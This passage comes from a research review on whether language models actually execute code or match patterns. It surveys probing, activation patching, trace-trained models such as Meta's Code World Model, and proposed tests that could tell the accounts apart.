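| Move left or right in a corridor with a wall at each end | 2 (with a slightly modified network) |
| Shuffle four items | A fixed number, however large T is |
| Shuffle five items | A number that grows with log T |

The last row relies on the associative scan, the method of combining updates in pairs, which works for every finite automaton.

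The jump between four items and five comes from algebra. Suppose five variables start with the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Swapping the first two and then the second and third gives 2, 3, 1, 4, 5. The same swaps in the opposite order give 3, 1, 2, 4, 5, so it isn't enough to count how often each swap occurs. With three or four items there is a way around this. Shuffles of three items, for instance, reduce to one counter that alternates between two values and another that cycles through three and depends on the first. A transformer can compute simple counters like these in one layer each. With five items, one can still count whether the number of swaps is odd or even, but that leaves 60 possible orders, and no arrangement of counters can tell them apart. (Some of Li and colleagues' networks started with this odd-or-even check.)

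Computer scientists express the limit in terms of circuits. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proved that one forward pass of a transformer can compute only what circuits in a class called TC⁰ can. The depth of these circuits stays fixed as the input gets longer, although each gate can count any number of inputs at once. Tracking shuffles of five items is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class whose circuits can get deeper as the input gets longer. A transformer with a fixed number of layers could therefore track such shuffles at every length only if the two classes are the same. In 2022, Liu and colleagues called whether they are the same a major open question and expected the answer to be no. The proof in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* assumes that the network calculates with limited precision, but *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to precision far beyond anything practical.

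The theorem has limited bearing on real programs, because the number of rounds a scan needs grows only logarithmically with the number of shuffles. A scan of a million shuffles takes only about 20 rounds, so a network with several dozen layers could in principle handle any list of shuffles that fits into a prompt.

A more serious obstacle is that a scan has to represent many updates as one. This is easy for shuffles, because any series of shuffles of five items equals one of 120 rearrangements. It is also easy for the toy program, where adding 3 and then 2 is the same as adding 5. But three variables that each range from 0 to 99 have a million possible states. In Liu and colleagues' general construction, the number of activations per token grows in proportion to the number of states, and real models have only a few thousand activations per token. If a program's updates can't be combined into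 one simple update, as with the rounds of MD5, a network has to do them one at a time.

### The shortcuts that training finds

To test whether networks learn shortcuts in practice, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 updates. For every automaton, including the one that shuffles five items, the best of 20 networks got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences. The harder automata needed more layers, as the theory predicts. Training was unstable, though, and some networks got worse after improving at first.

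These networks did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of sequences. The ones that tracked a flag had trained on sequences in which about half the inputs were flips. When that share changed, their accuracy dropped, especially at flip counts that were rare in training. They had probably learned to count the flips and memorized which counts are even. Checking whether the number of flips is even works for any sequence, but a memorized table fails for counts outside it. Accuracy also fell on sequences longer than those in training.

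Liu and colleagues could prevent both failures by training the networks to write down each state and to pay more attention to recent tokens. The limit on layers applies to each token separately, so writing a thousand states gives the network a thousand passes through its layers. This gives a theoretical reason for the large drop in accuracy that researchers see when they turn a model's reasoning off.

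In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned the shuffling problem into Python. In their data, a session of 64 commands rearranges five variables, and occasional `print` commands reveal part of the current order. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to predict the text of such sessions. When each command swapped just two variables, the model's accuracy fell quickly as the prints became less frequent. When the commands could rearrange all five, it didn't learn the task.

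The depth limit alone can't explain this, since Liu and colleagues' networks tracked 100 updates with at most 16 layers. But those networks saw the correct state after every update during training, and transformers also did worse when Liu and colleagues hid some of the states. A transformer may have enough layers for a shortcut and still fail to learn it from the kind of evidence ordinary code provides.

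Siems and colleagues also trained a different type of network, which passes a memory from each token to the next. It learned the five-variable task and still got it right on sessions longer than any in its training data. A transformer of the same size, trained on the same sessions, did not.

### Reading activations and changing them

To train a *probe*, a researcher runs a network on many programs, saves the activations at a certain layer and token, and trains a small classifier to predict something from them, such as the value of a variable. The simplest kind is linear. If h stands for the activations, it computes

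scores = W h + b

with one score for each possible value, and picks the value with the highest score. Training sets W and b. If the probe then works on new programs, the activations contain information about the variable.

Probe results can be misleading because the probe may do part of the computation itself. If the activations contained only the list [3, 1, 2], a powerful enough probe could learn to add up the larger numbers, and it would seem to find a total that the network had never computed. Even information that the network did compute may have no effect on its answer.

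*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, by Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), gives an example of information that was easy to read but hard to use. The researchers tested whether language models represent the role a variable plays. In the toy program, `total` is a *gatherer*, a variable that accumulates values. Probes on five models could distinguish variables with a given role from similar variables without it, with an average precision of 0.90, where chance is 0.50. The researchers then pushed some of the models' activations in directions associated with a role while the models wrote short programs. This often changed the roles in the code, but often broke the code too. The chosen directions were not clearly better than random ones at changing roles while leaving a program able to pass its tests.

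*Activation patching* tests more directly whether the network uses a piece of information. Suppose a model answers 5 for the toy program on [3, 1, 2] and 11 on [9, 1, 2]. A researcher can copy the activations at one layer and token from the second run into the first and let the network finish. If the answer changes from 5 to 11, the network uses something there that depends on the first number, but the patch doesn't show how. A patch that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, since the same information may be available somewhere else.

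Patching can also help distinguish procedures. A network that processed a list of swaps in order would combine one more swap at each layer, while a network that used a scan would double the number of swaps combined at each layer. Li and colleagues used patterns like these, together with probes, to identify the mechanisms in their networks.

### A robot's position in a grid

Jin and Rinard trained their 350-million-parameter robot model on 500,000 short programs. The programs used five commands (move, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put one down) on an 8-by-8 grid, with no loops or branches. Each program came with five pairs of starting and final grids. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs the model wrote turned every starting grid into the right final one.

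After each command, the probes had to predict the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faced, and whether there was an obstacle ahead. Their accuracy rose along with the model's ability to write correct programs during the second half of training.

Jin and Rinard tested whether the probes were computing the robot's states themselves instead of reading them from the model's activations. They kept the activations but changed what the commands meant, recalculated the robot's states under the new rules, and trained new probes to predict those states. If the activations held only a list of the commands so far, a probe should learn the new rules as easily as the real ones. The table shows the probes' combined accuracy, in percent, for the robot's current state.

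| Probe | Real rules | Left and right swapped | All five commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did better with the real rules, so the activations seem to contain more than a list of commands. But the most powerful probe scored 76.1% on rules the model had no reason to learn. That probe may have worked out the states from the commands, or translated the real states into the new ones. Either way, most of its 82.3% score on the real rules isn't evidence that the model tracked the robot. The linear probe's 10-point drop is more convincing, because a linear probe can do little by itself.

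Jin and Rinard call this an intervention, but they changed the probe's task without editing the model's activations. The experiment therefore can't show that the model uses the robot's position when it chooses the next command.

### Looking up one variable

Wu and colleagues used both probes and patching on the same network, and the results differ sharply. Their programs have 16 assignments followed by a question about one variable. Here is a short version without the irrelevant lines:

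```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The network has 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters. Wu and colleagues first tested whether it keeps a full program state, as an interpreter would. They trained linear probes to predict the values of all 26 possible variables at the end of each line, including whether each variable had a value yet. At the best layer, the probe predicted the complete state correctly only 8.9% of the time. For variables that had a value, the probe got 30.9% right.

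Even 8.9% may overstate what the probes found. After the first line, the state is a single variable whose name and value appear in that line. If the test covered all 16 lines equally, a probe that got only this state right would already score 6%.

Patching gave much clearer results. The researchers changed the number at the start of the chain, such as the 8 above, and copied activations from the changed program into the original. When the answer wasn't on the first line, they could trace the number from the 8 to the `b` in the second line, to the `q` in the third, and then to the question. Most of this movement happened in layers 6 to 9. One attention component in layer 8 took part in both the second and third steps of the chain, which suggests that the network reuses an operation instead of having a separate one for each step.

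Wu and colleagues also found a small set of directions in the activations that encode numbers and another set that encodes variable names. Swapping only the number directions between two programs changed the answer as expected 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87% of the time. These swaps are strong evidence that the network uses the encoded values, which a probe could not have shown.

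They conclude that the network tracks only what it needs to answer the question, not the complete state. This is probably true of the last stage, where it looks up the queried variable, but it is less clear for the earlier lines. Information flows only from left to right, so the computation at the second line can't depend on which variable is queried at the end. The network presumably does similar work for the irrelevant lines. Many of the values could then be present in the activations, each at its own line, without the full state being available at any single token. The probes would have missed this because they were applied to one token at a time.

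When the answer was not on one of the first two lines, the network also handled chains of up to 13 assignments, although it had trained on chains of at most four. With 12 layers, it can't have followed 13 assignments at a rate of one per layer, so it may have learned to combine several, as a scan does. Or it may have succeeded simply because there were few other numbers to confuse with the answer. If these programs still had 16 assignments, a chain of 13 left only three other lines.

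### Readable before it is usable

Language models trained on ordinary text and code are harder to study than a network trained only on assignments. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 16 such models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote 24,300 short Python programs that each have a single-digit answer, and had the models give that digit immediately.

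At each layer, the researchers tested the activations at the last token of the prompt in two ways. First, they used a linear probe to try to read the answer from the activations. Second, in a form of patching, they copied the activations into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, and ran the remaining layers. If the model then favored the right digit, those layers could use the copied activations.

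In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, the answer became readable an average of 10.7 layers before it became usable. Chen and colleagues call this interval *brewing*. In the other models, brewing took up 24% to 42% of the layers.

The size of this gap depends partly on how Chen and colleagues defined it. They counted the answer as usable only at layers where the probe was also right, so the gap could never be negative. Without this condition, the probe was right at least as early as the patching test for 74.2% of programs. A probe that guesses among ten digits will also be right at some early layer by luck. The average gap stayed at around 10 layers when they required two or three correct layers in a row, but neighboring layers have similar activations, so a lucky guess may well last for several layers. An early probe may also pick up on hints. In some programs, for instance, the answer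 is a number that appears in the code and passes through several functions unchanged.

The type of program affects where the model goes wrong. When Chen and colleagues raised the number of arithmetic steps from two to four, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reached a usable answer and then lost it in later layers in 48% of cases, up from 25%. With more deeply nested function calls, the usual problem was that a readable answer never became usable.

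For some of the lost answers, the researchers mixed the earlier, usable activations back into the network two layers later. This corrected 48% of the wrong answers on average. But when they did the same for answers that had been right, only 60% to 96% stayed correct, depending on the type of program. The results are therefore better evidence that the earlier activations mattered than that the later layers only did damage.

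### A loop and the same steps written out

Chen and colleagues also compared loops with unrolled code. Here is a simplified version of one pair:

```
def run(n, p, q):
    for i in range(n):
        p, q = q, p + 1
    return p

result = run(4, 3, 4)
```

```
def run():
    p, q = 3, 4
    p, q = q, p + 1
    p, q = q, p + 1
    p, q = q, p + 1
    p, q = q, p + 1
    return p

result = run()
```

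In both programs, the values of p and q go from (3, 4) through (4, 4), (4, 5) and (5, 5) to (5, 6), and the result is 5. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had found that unrolling loops lowered accuracy more than any other change they tried that keeps a program's meaning, even though unrolling removes the need to count passes. The table shows what happened to the answer inside Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, as a percentage of the programs for which the probe could read it at some layer.

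| What happened to the answer | Loop | Unrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Became usable and stayed correct | 35.5 | 28.0 |
| Became usable, then the model gave a wrong answer | 31.1 | 26.7 |
| Never became usable, and a wrong digit took over | 9.5 | 10.4 |
| Never became usable, with no clear favorite | 23.8 | 34.9 |

The answer became readable at about the same depth in both versions, but after that point it more often failed to become usable in the unrolled code.

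For programs that update two variables, like the pair above, the researchers looked for the layers responsible. They copied the output of the feedforward parts of layers 25 and 26 from the loop run into the unrolled run. This closed 83% of the gap in how strongly the model favored the right digit but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying only layer 26's output closed 60% of the gap, compared with 30% when the output came from an unrelated program as a control. The late feedforward layers seem to contribute, though part of the effect doesn't depend on which program the activations came from.

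The difference suggests that the network depends on how the code looks, perhaps because loops are much more common in its training data than the same line repeated four times. The layout may also matter. In the loop version, the starting values 3 and 4 are in the last line of code, right before the question, while in the unrolled version they are near the top.

### When a comment contradicts the code

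Names and comments don't affect what a program does, so an interpreter ignores them. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, tested whether models do too. They wrote 45 sets of three short Python programs. One set involves a check for even numbers:

| Version | Word in the name or comment | Remainder the code checks for |
|---|---|---|
| Everything agrees | even | 0 |
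| Changed word | odd | 0 |
| Changed code | even | 1 |

Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters predicted the output. These are the percentages they got right:

| Model | Everything agrees | Changed word | Changed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9 | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 64.4 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8 | 35.6 | 33.3 |

The programs in the middle column differ from those in the first only in a name or comment, and the correct output is the same, but accuracy is 20 to 44 points lower. Many of the errors were the answers the misleading word suggested. Such answers made up as much as 49% of a model's responses to the conflicting programs.

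These rates don't measure how often models make this mistake in general, because Abdelsalam and colleagues kept a pair of programs only if the conflict misled at least one of the four models. That rule alone guarantees that the models follow the misleading word at least a quarter of the time on average. The experiment shows that a word can override the code in these models, and the examples are then used to study where in the network this happens.

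For that, the researchers patched activations between the agreeing and conflicting versions. They measured the model's preference m for one version's answer over the other's, and calculated

recovery = (m after the patch − m before) / (m in the other version − m before)

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it moved the preference all the way to that of the other version. The effect appeared in three places:

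| Where the patch worked | Typical layer | Median recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | 2 | 1.01 |
| A few tokens in between | 10 to 11 | 0.52 |
| The last token of the prompt | 23 to 26 | 1.00 |

Two of these results are almost inevitable. The prompts differ only in the changed part, so replacing the activations there at an early layer nearly turns one prompt into the other. The model produces its answer from the last token, so replacing that token's activations at a late layer nearly replaces the answer. The middle row is more informative, because usually only one or a few of the tokens in between carried much of the effect.

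In the even-number example, one of these tokens was the 0 in the code. The researchers had changed only the word "even" to "odd", but by the middle layers, the activations at the 0 depended on that word. This suggests that the comment affected how the model processed the code, and that the model didn't work out the code's answer separately and then choose between it and the comment.

### Partial states and partial execution

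These networks don't work like an ordinary interpreter, which would keep the value of every variable and ignore comments. But they also don't simply recall the output of familiar programs. In Wu and colleagues' network, exchanging the number directions between two programs exchanged their answers, which is hard to explain unless the network uses intermediate values. The network also did just as well when a tenth of all combinations of variable and number were missing from its training data.

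A network could keep only part of a program's state and still execute the program, just as some programming languages, such as Haskell, run programs while calculating a value only when something needs it. Abdelsalam and colleagues' changed words, and to a lesser extent the unrolled loops, are better evidence against execution, because the models' answers depended on things that make no difference when the program runs.

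The clearest evidence for execution comes from a different kind of network than the clearest evidence against it. Wu and colleagues trained their network only on assignments, and added irrelevant chains to defeat simpler strategies. The models that followed misleading comments had learned from ordinary text and code, where a comment is usually right and is often the quickest guide to what a function does. Such models may still contain machinery like that in Wu and colleagues' network. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davies and others that traced variable lookup in LLaMA-13B to nine attention components and one feedforward layer.

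All four studies used models with at most 14 billion parameters, partly because patching requires access to a network's activations, which companies don't give outsiders for their strongest models. Larger models have more layers and may have learned better shortcuts. The studies also provide little evidence about reasoning models, which can write down the program's state. To see whether such a model executes a program, a researcher would have to patch its activations while it writes a trace and check whether it computes each new total from the previous one.

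## Models trained on execution traces

Most language models learn about programs mainly from source code, which rarely shows what happens when a program runs. A few research groups have also trained models on records of real runs. If a network can learn to simulate execution, these models should be among the best at it. They write their steps in a fixed format, so software can check each one.

### Code World Model

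The largest such effort is Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model (CWM). Meta trained it on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then on another 5 trillion. About 30% of the second batch was new data, made up of execution traces and recordings of an AI agent working on software. The traces came from more than 120 million Python functions, solutions to contest problems, and the tests of real software projects.

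CWM's trace format resembles the scratchpads of Nye and colleagues. At each step the model writes the local variables, then the line of code that runs next. Two dots stand for a value that hasn't changed. The trace of the toy program on [3, 1, 2] would begin like this:

| Variables before the line runs | Line |
|---|---|
| numbers: [3, 1, 2] | `def f(numbers):` |
| numbers: .. | `total = 0` |
| numbers: .., total: 0 | `for x in numbers:` |
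| numbers: .., total: .., x: 3 | `if x > 1:` |
| numbers: .., total: .., x: .. | `total += x` |
| numbers: .., total: 3, x: .. | `for x in numbers:` |

Meta's researchers trained smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on different mixtures of data to measure what the traces contribute. Each row of the table adds one kind of data to the row above. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in software projects. All figures are percentages.

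| Training data | CRUXEval outputs | CRUXEval inputs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| General mixture | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| Plus proposed code changes from GitHub | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| Plus execution traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
| Plus recordings of the agent | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

Training on traces raised scores by 29 points on output prediction and 6 on input prediction, but made no difference to bug fixing. The bug-fixing test can detect improvement, since training on the agent recordings raised scores on it by almost 4 points. So a model can become much better at predicting what code does without becoming better at fixing it, at least at this size.

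The full CWM can answer a CRUXEval question in several ways. It can write a complete trace, reason in ordinary prose, or give the output immediately, either in plain text or by jumping to the last step of a trace. *CWM* reports accuracy for each method before and after reinforcement learning, the final stage of training, which rewarded the model for solving coding and math problems:

| Method | Before reinforcement learning | After |
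|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, plain text | 67.8 | 66.6 |
| Immediate answer, trace format | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| Full trace | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning in prose | 83.3 | 94.3 |

In the final model, prose reasoning beats the full trace by almost 7 points, but it uses an average of 1,164 tokens, compared with 497 for the full trace. Before reinforcement learning, the full trace was ahead by 4 points. The final gap more likely reflects how much practice the model got at reasoning in prose during reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that writing out every state is a worse method.

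CWM's score fell by almost 30 points when it had to predict the end of a trace immediately, which shows that it did not learn to run programs without writing out the steps.

In CWM's full traces, 96.9% of the states and 96.5% of the lines exactly matched the real run. If errors were independent, 96.9% accuracy would mean that only 73% of ten-step runs had no wrong states, yet CWM got 88% of the outputs right. Some runs probably contain many errors, because one wrong value makes the values that depend on it wrong too, and some outputs are right despite a wrong state that doesn't affect them.

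### Trouble with strings

In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) looked for patterns in CWM's mistakes. The most common involved strings (pieces of text). The correct output is a string for 46% of all CRUXEval questions, but for 73% of the ones CWM got wrong. Fewer failures came from long runs, where the trace reached the 8,000-token limit before the program ended.

Rahmani then tested short programs that apply one function to the result of another, with no loops or branches. CWM got every five-function program right for seven types of data other than strings, such as numbers, lists and sets. With only ten programs of each type, the test could have missed a modest error rate on any one type, but 70 out of 70 is still impressive.

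For strings, the test used 15 functions that CWM applied correctly 95.3% of the time, on average, when each was used alone. The last column shows the accuracy expected from that average if each function had the same chance of error in a longer program.

| Functions applied | Correct | Predicted from single functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 91% |
| 3 | 58% | 87% |
| 4 | 39% | 82% |
| 5 | 25% | 79% |

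Rahmani attributes the difference to how models divide text into tokens. For example, a program that splits the string "a-.-.b" wherever "-." occurs should return "a", an empty string and "b", but CWM answered "a", "-" and "b". On its own, "-." is a single token, but the longer string is divided into "a", "-", ".-", "." and "b", so that token never appears. Each function can also change how the string divides into tokens, which could explain why errors grow so quickly.

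This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate it from other differences between the functions. Several of the non-string functions do something trivial, such as return a value unchanged or add a 0 to a list, while the string functions do things like change the case of every other letter. Strings can also get longer at each step. For example, putting a dash between all the letters nearly doubles the length. Rahmani rewrote the failed programs so that the trace showed more of the intermediate values and, in some cases, the individual characters. This fixed only 3 to 5 of every 100 string programs, although the rewrites covered only some string operations.

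Whatever the exact cause, these mistakes don't suggest that CWM recalls the usual output of familiar programs, since it can follow the lines in the right order and still get a string wrong.

### Updating the state and finding the next line

Rahmani also gave CWM the task from Siems and colleagues in which each line of code rearranges five variables, for example:

```
a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d
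```

CWM's accuracy fell as the programs got longer and collapsed beyond 64 lines, even though it wrote all five values after every line. That should make the task easy, because each step only requires moving five numbers around. The errors typically began when CWM wrote the wrong next line. In Rahmani's example, the values that follow the wrong line are correct for that line but not for the program.

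When the software supplied the correct line at each step and CWM had to work out only the values, accuracy was still 90% after 128 lines. If errors were independent, that would mean about 99.9% accuracy per update.

At every step, an interpreter has to update the values and find the next instruction. CWM was very good at updating the values but made mistakes in finding the next instruction, even though these programs have no branches and it only had to copy the line below the current one.

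CWM's trace format may make it harder for a model to track its position in a program. That position is part of the program state, but CWM records the text of each line without a line number, so the trace doesn't show which of two identical lines the model has reached. If each line is a random arrangement of five variables, there are only 120 possible lines. About two thirds of the lines in a 128-line program then also occur elsewhere in it, compared with 6% in an eight-line program. A model that looks for the line it has just written and copies the one below will often find several matches.

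Correcting the written lines in this experiment also corrected the final values, so CWM's answers depended on its trace, as causal faithfulness requires. In Somov and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, changing Qwen3-235B's trace usually did not change its answer.

(GPT-5's accuracy on these programs also fell with length, but its instructions were to give only the final values. The result therefore says little about how well it could do by writing out each state.)

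### How much of the run to keep

A full trace gets longer with every step, and the model has to find its latest values in an ever larger text. Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, compared several alternatives. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on about 1.5 million runs, using three kinds of scratchpad:

- A *full* scratchpad lists every variable after every line.
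- A *compact* scratchpad lists only the variables that changed.
- A *dynamic* scratchpad holds a single state. The model reads the code and the current state, writes the next state, and starts the next step without the earlier ones.

A dynamic scratchpad has to include some information that a full history makes obvious. If a loop goes through the letters a, b and a, a state in which the current letter is "a" could belong to the first pass or the third. The researchers therefore added a counter for each loop.

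They tested the models on CRUXEval and on three programs that can run for a very long time. One counts the steps a number takes to reach 1 in a Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1. The others are a four-bit binary counter and a program that calculates Fibonacci numbers.

| Method | CRUXEval outputs | Collatz | Binary counter | Fibonacci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
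| Immediate answer | 49.3% | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Full scratchpad | 78.7% | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Compact scratchpad | 79.7% | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Dynamic, one line at a time | 73.3% | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Dynamic, up to ten lines at a time | 60.8% | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 5 of 5 |

Traces include the outputs of many functions, so some of the gain in Meta's comparison could come from practice at predicting outputs. In the first row, training on outputs alone raised Llama's CRUXEval score from 37.8% to 49.3%, while training it to write traces raised it to almost 80%. Most of the benefit seems to come from writing the steps.

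On CRUXEval, the dynamic scratchpad did slightly worse than the full one, mainly because the model had to find its place in a string from scratch on every pass through a loop. With the dynamic scratchpad, the model predicted 96.3% of individual states correctly, and its correct answers took an average of 8.3 steps. Raising 0.963 to the power of 8.3 gives 73%, almost exactly the model's score on whole programs. The match is partly luck, since failed runs may have been longer, but it is what one would expect from a model that executes programs one line at a time and occasionally makes a mistake.

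On the binary counter, the dynamic model made 14,055 correct predictions in a row. At 96.3% accuracy per step, such a run would be practically impossible, so these steps must have been much easier than those in CRUXEval. Four bits have only 16 combinations, and the program goes through them repeatedly. Even so, the correct answers almost certainly came from the written states, because the model that answered immediately got only one of the nine inputs right. The text the dynamic model reads at each step stays short, however long the run. It failed only on the second-largest input and succeeded on the largest.

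### A model that can skip ahead

Programmers rarely look at every state of a run. They use a debugger, which can pause a program at a chosen line, called a *breakpoint*, and show the variables there. Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, trained language models to respond to debugger commands. When told to jump to a breakpoint or to the end of a function, the model has to write the state at that point without writing the states in between. It can also work backwards from a result to inputs that might have produced it.

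One of these models was CWM with further training on debugger commands. When it jumped straight to the end of a CRUXEval function, it got 77.9% of the outputs right, compared with 58.1% for the original CWM in a similar test. When the prompt also included the line that returns the result, it scored 83.2%, about 5 points below CWM's score when it wrote full traces.

A model that can write an accurate trace may not need one for a short function. It may compute several updates inside the network or find a shortcut, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. Accuracy fell as the model skipped more of the run, especially for a smaller model with 1.8 billion parameters. This fits the mixture account, since one network can follow a program line by line or jump ahead, with more risk of error on longer jumps.

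Beck and colleagues also found that their models predicted the next line reliably and made most of their mistakes in the values of variables. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues' dynamic model showed the same pattern on CRUXEval, with 99.5% accuracy on the next line and 97.7% on the variables. Rahmani found the opposite with rearranged variables, probably because the programs were different. The rearrangement task has simple values and lines that all look alike, while ordinary code has lines that are easy to tell apart and values that can be complicated.

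### How far the results carry over to general models

Trace-trained models show that a transformer can learn to carry a program's state through many steps if it writes the state down, but not that a general model does this when it explains a program in prose. Even CWM can predict an output in several ways, and the most accurate is prose reasoning, which doesn't require it to record every state.

Training on prose explanations may encourage shortcuts. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, had a language model rewrite real traces as ordinary explanations. One advantage they list is that an explanation can summarize a long loop, for example by stating that it reverses a string. Training on these explanations raised the CRUXEval score of Qwen2.5-7B from 48.5% to 75.5%. Such examples give a model practice both at following states and at recognizing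 when it can skip them.

The final stage of training also matters a lot. The released version of CWM correctly predicted 57.7% of outputs on one set of contest programs, although its training had included traces of such programs. A version that Maimon and colleagues trained with rewards for correct outputs got 85.0%. General reasoning models also learn from rewards for correct answers, so they could become good at predicting program outputs without seeing many traces.

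Exposure to traces isn't enough to make a model good at execution. In *Do Code Semantics Help?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three general models to repair programs, with traces in several formats as part of the prompt. DeepSeek-Coder then predicted between 54.2% and 58.1% of CRUXEval outputs correctly, depending on the format, compared with 56.6% after the same training without traces. This result is compatible with CWM's, because these models mostly learned to read traces while fixing bugs, whereas CWM learned to write them and trained on far more data.

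The benefits for writing code are also limited. When Armengol-Estapé and colleagues mixed compact traces into Llama's ordinary training data, its score on writing short Python functions rose only from 56.7% to 58.5%. Maimon and colleagues raised scores on contest problems by 2 to 8 points by having a model write several solutions, predict what each would do on the example tests, and submit the one it predicted would pass the most. The ability to predict execution seems to help most when the procedure requires the model to use it.

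CWM's weaknesses may not carry over to general models either. They could have the same trouble with strings, but Gemini 3 Pro's near-perfect CRUXEval score shows that a strong model can largely overcome it on short functions. Any model that copies code as it goes could lose track of identical lines, though one that reasons in prose can number its steps.

It is also becoming harder to distinguish models trained on execution traces from those that weren't. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes a training dataset of 1.3 million programs in 14 programming languages, paired with traces. The traces record selected events, such as branches and changes to variables, instead of every line. Developers of the strongest closed models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how many traces those models were trained on.

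## Tests that could tell the accounts apart

A correct output fits all three accounts, so a useful test makes different procedures give different answers. Even a model's mistakes are then evidence about which procedure it used.

Researchers could run the first two tests below on any model. To edit a trace, they also need to write part of the model's response themselves, which closed reasoning models often don't allow. To swap internal state, they need a model with *open weights*, meaning that anyone can download the network and inspect it.

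### New values or a new path

In the toy program, [3, 1, 2] and [5, 0, 9] follow the same path because their first and third numbers pass the test on line 4. In [0, 4, 8], the second and third numbers pass instead, so the path is different, though all three runs take 11 steps. The program returns 12 for [0, 4, 8], but a model that followed the earlier path would add the first and third numbers and output 8.

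A researcher could build thousands of such pairs from unfamiliar programs. A fuzzer can generate inputs, ordinary software can record the path and length of each run, and symbolic execution can supply inputs for paths the fuzzer rarely reaches. The inputs shouldn't come from the model under test. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) uses fuzzing to check model-written code, and it starts from a benchmark's own inputs because a model's code might look better on inputs from the same model.

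An executor should do about equally well on inputs that take the usual path and inputs that take an unusual one. A pattern matcher should do worse on the unusual ones, and many of its wrong answers should be the ones the usual path would give. A pattern matcher might still get both lists right on the toy program by recognizing that it sums the larger numbers, so the test needs programs with a rare branch that changes the result in an unexpected way. On the mixture account, the gap should appear only where the usual path has a shortcut that the model applies without checking.

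The new path may also contain harder code. A model that executes programs but gets one library function wrong will fail on every path that calls it. To control for this, researchers can test each operation separately and keep only the ones the model usually gets right. Rahmani did this with 25 string functions, dropping those that Code World Model got wrong more than 10% of the time, which left 15.

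The closest experiment so far is in *The Path Not Taken* (2026). In its benchmark, DexBench, a model must identify which lines a program runs on a given input, then change the input so that the program takes another branch. The second task requires a search, so a model could fail it even if it can follow both paths. The CES study also compared inputs on the same and different paths, using 16 models. Counting the answers that match the original input's path would be useful in either study.

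### With a formula or without one

The contest program abc310_e, whose answer on a regular input follows a formula, suggests a second test. These three inputs all take ten passes through its loop:

| Input | Kind | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0101010101 | Regular | 30 |
| 0101000101 | Regular except for the sixth character | 33 |
| 0110100011 | Irregular | 36 |

The actual test would use strings of about a thousand characters and record how much the model writes. A model that steps through the loop should write about the same amount for all three strings and be about equally accurate on each. A model that uses the formula should write much less for the first string and be more accurate on it. On the second, a model that checks whether the formula applies should detect the changed character, while one that applies it without checking will answer 30. A model that only recalls what such programs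 usually return has no basis for answering on any of these strings and should mostly be wrong, however much it writes.

Repetition could hide the difference, because a model that steps through a long row of identical pairs may lose its place, as Code World Model apparently did with identical lines of code. The regular input would then be the harder one. Numbering the characters in the prompt should help. Researchers should also choose irregular strings whose outputs have as many digits as the regular one's, and they shouldn't limit how much a model can write. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) object to studies that fix the number of reasoning steps, since a model needs more steps for a longer search.

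StateBench, the benchmark of long assignment lists, comes close to this design because its lists have equal lengths but different kinds of updates. A record of what the four models wrote could show whether they made mistakes applying the shortcut to the long lists of additions or never applied it.

### Editing a value in the trace

In this test, software pauses a model partway through its trace, changes one value and lets the model continue. If the software changes the first total in the toy run from 3 to 10, an executor answers 12. A recaller still answers 5, and so does a checker, because it corrects the error.

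If a model corrects an error in the trace, the result is ambiguous. The model may have gone back to the code and redone the addition, which is execution, or it may have recalled the answer 5 and changed the trace because it was leading to a different one. Some models also correct errors without marking the correction in their output, and then the text looks the same whether the model redid the addition or recalled the answer.

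Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* that models often correct mistakes silently, reaching a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but then giving the right final answer. They inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' reasoning about school math problems. Three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters corrected the mistake silently in 55% to 78% of cases and openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly in 42.7% of cases and silently in 20.1%.

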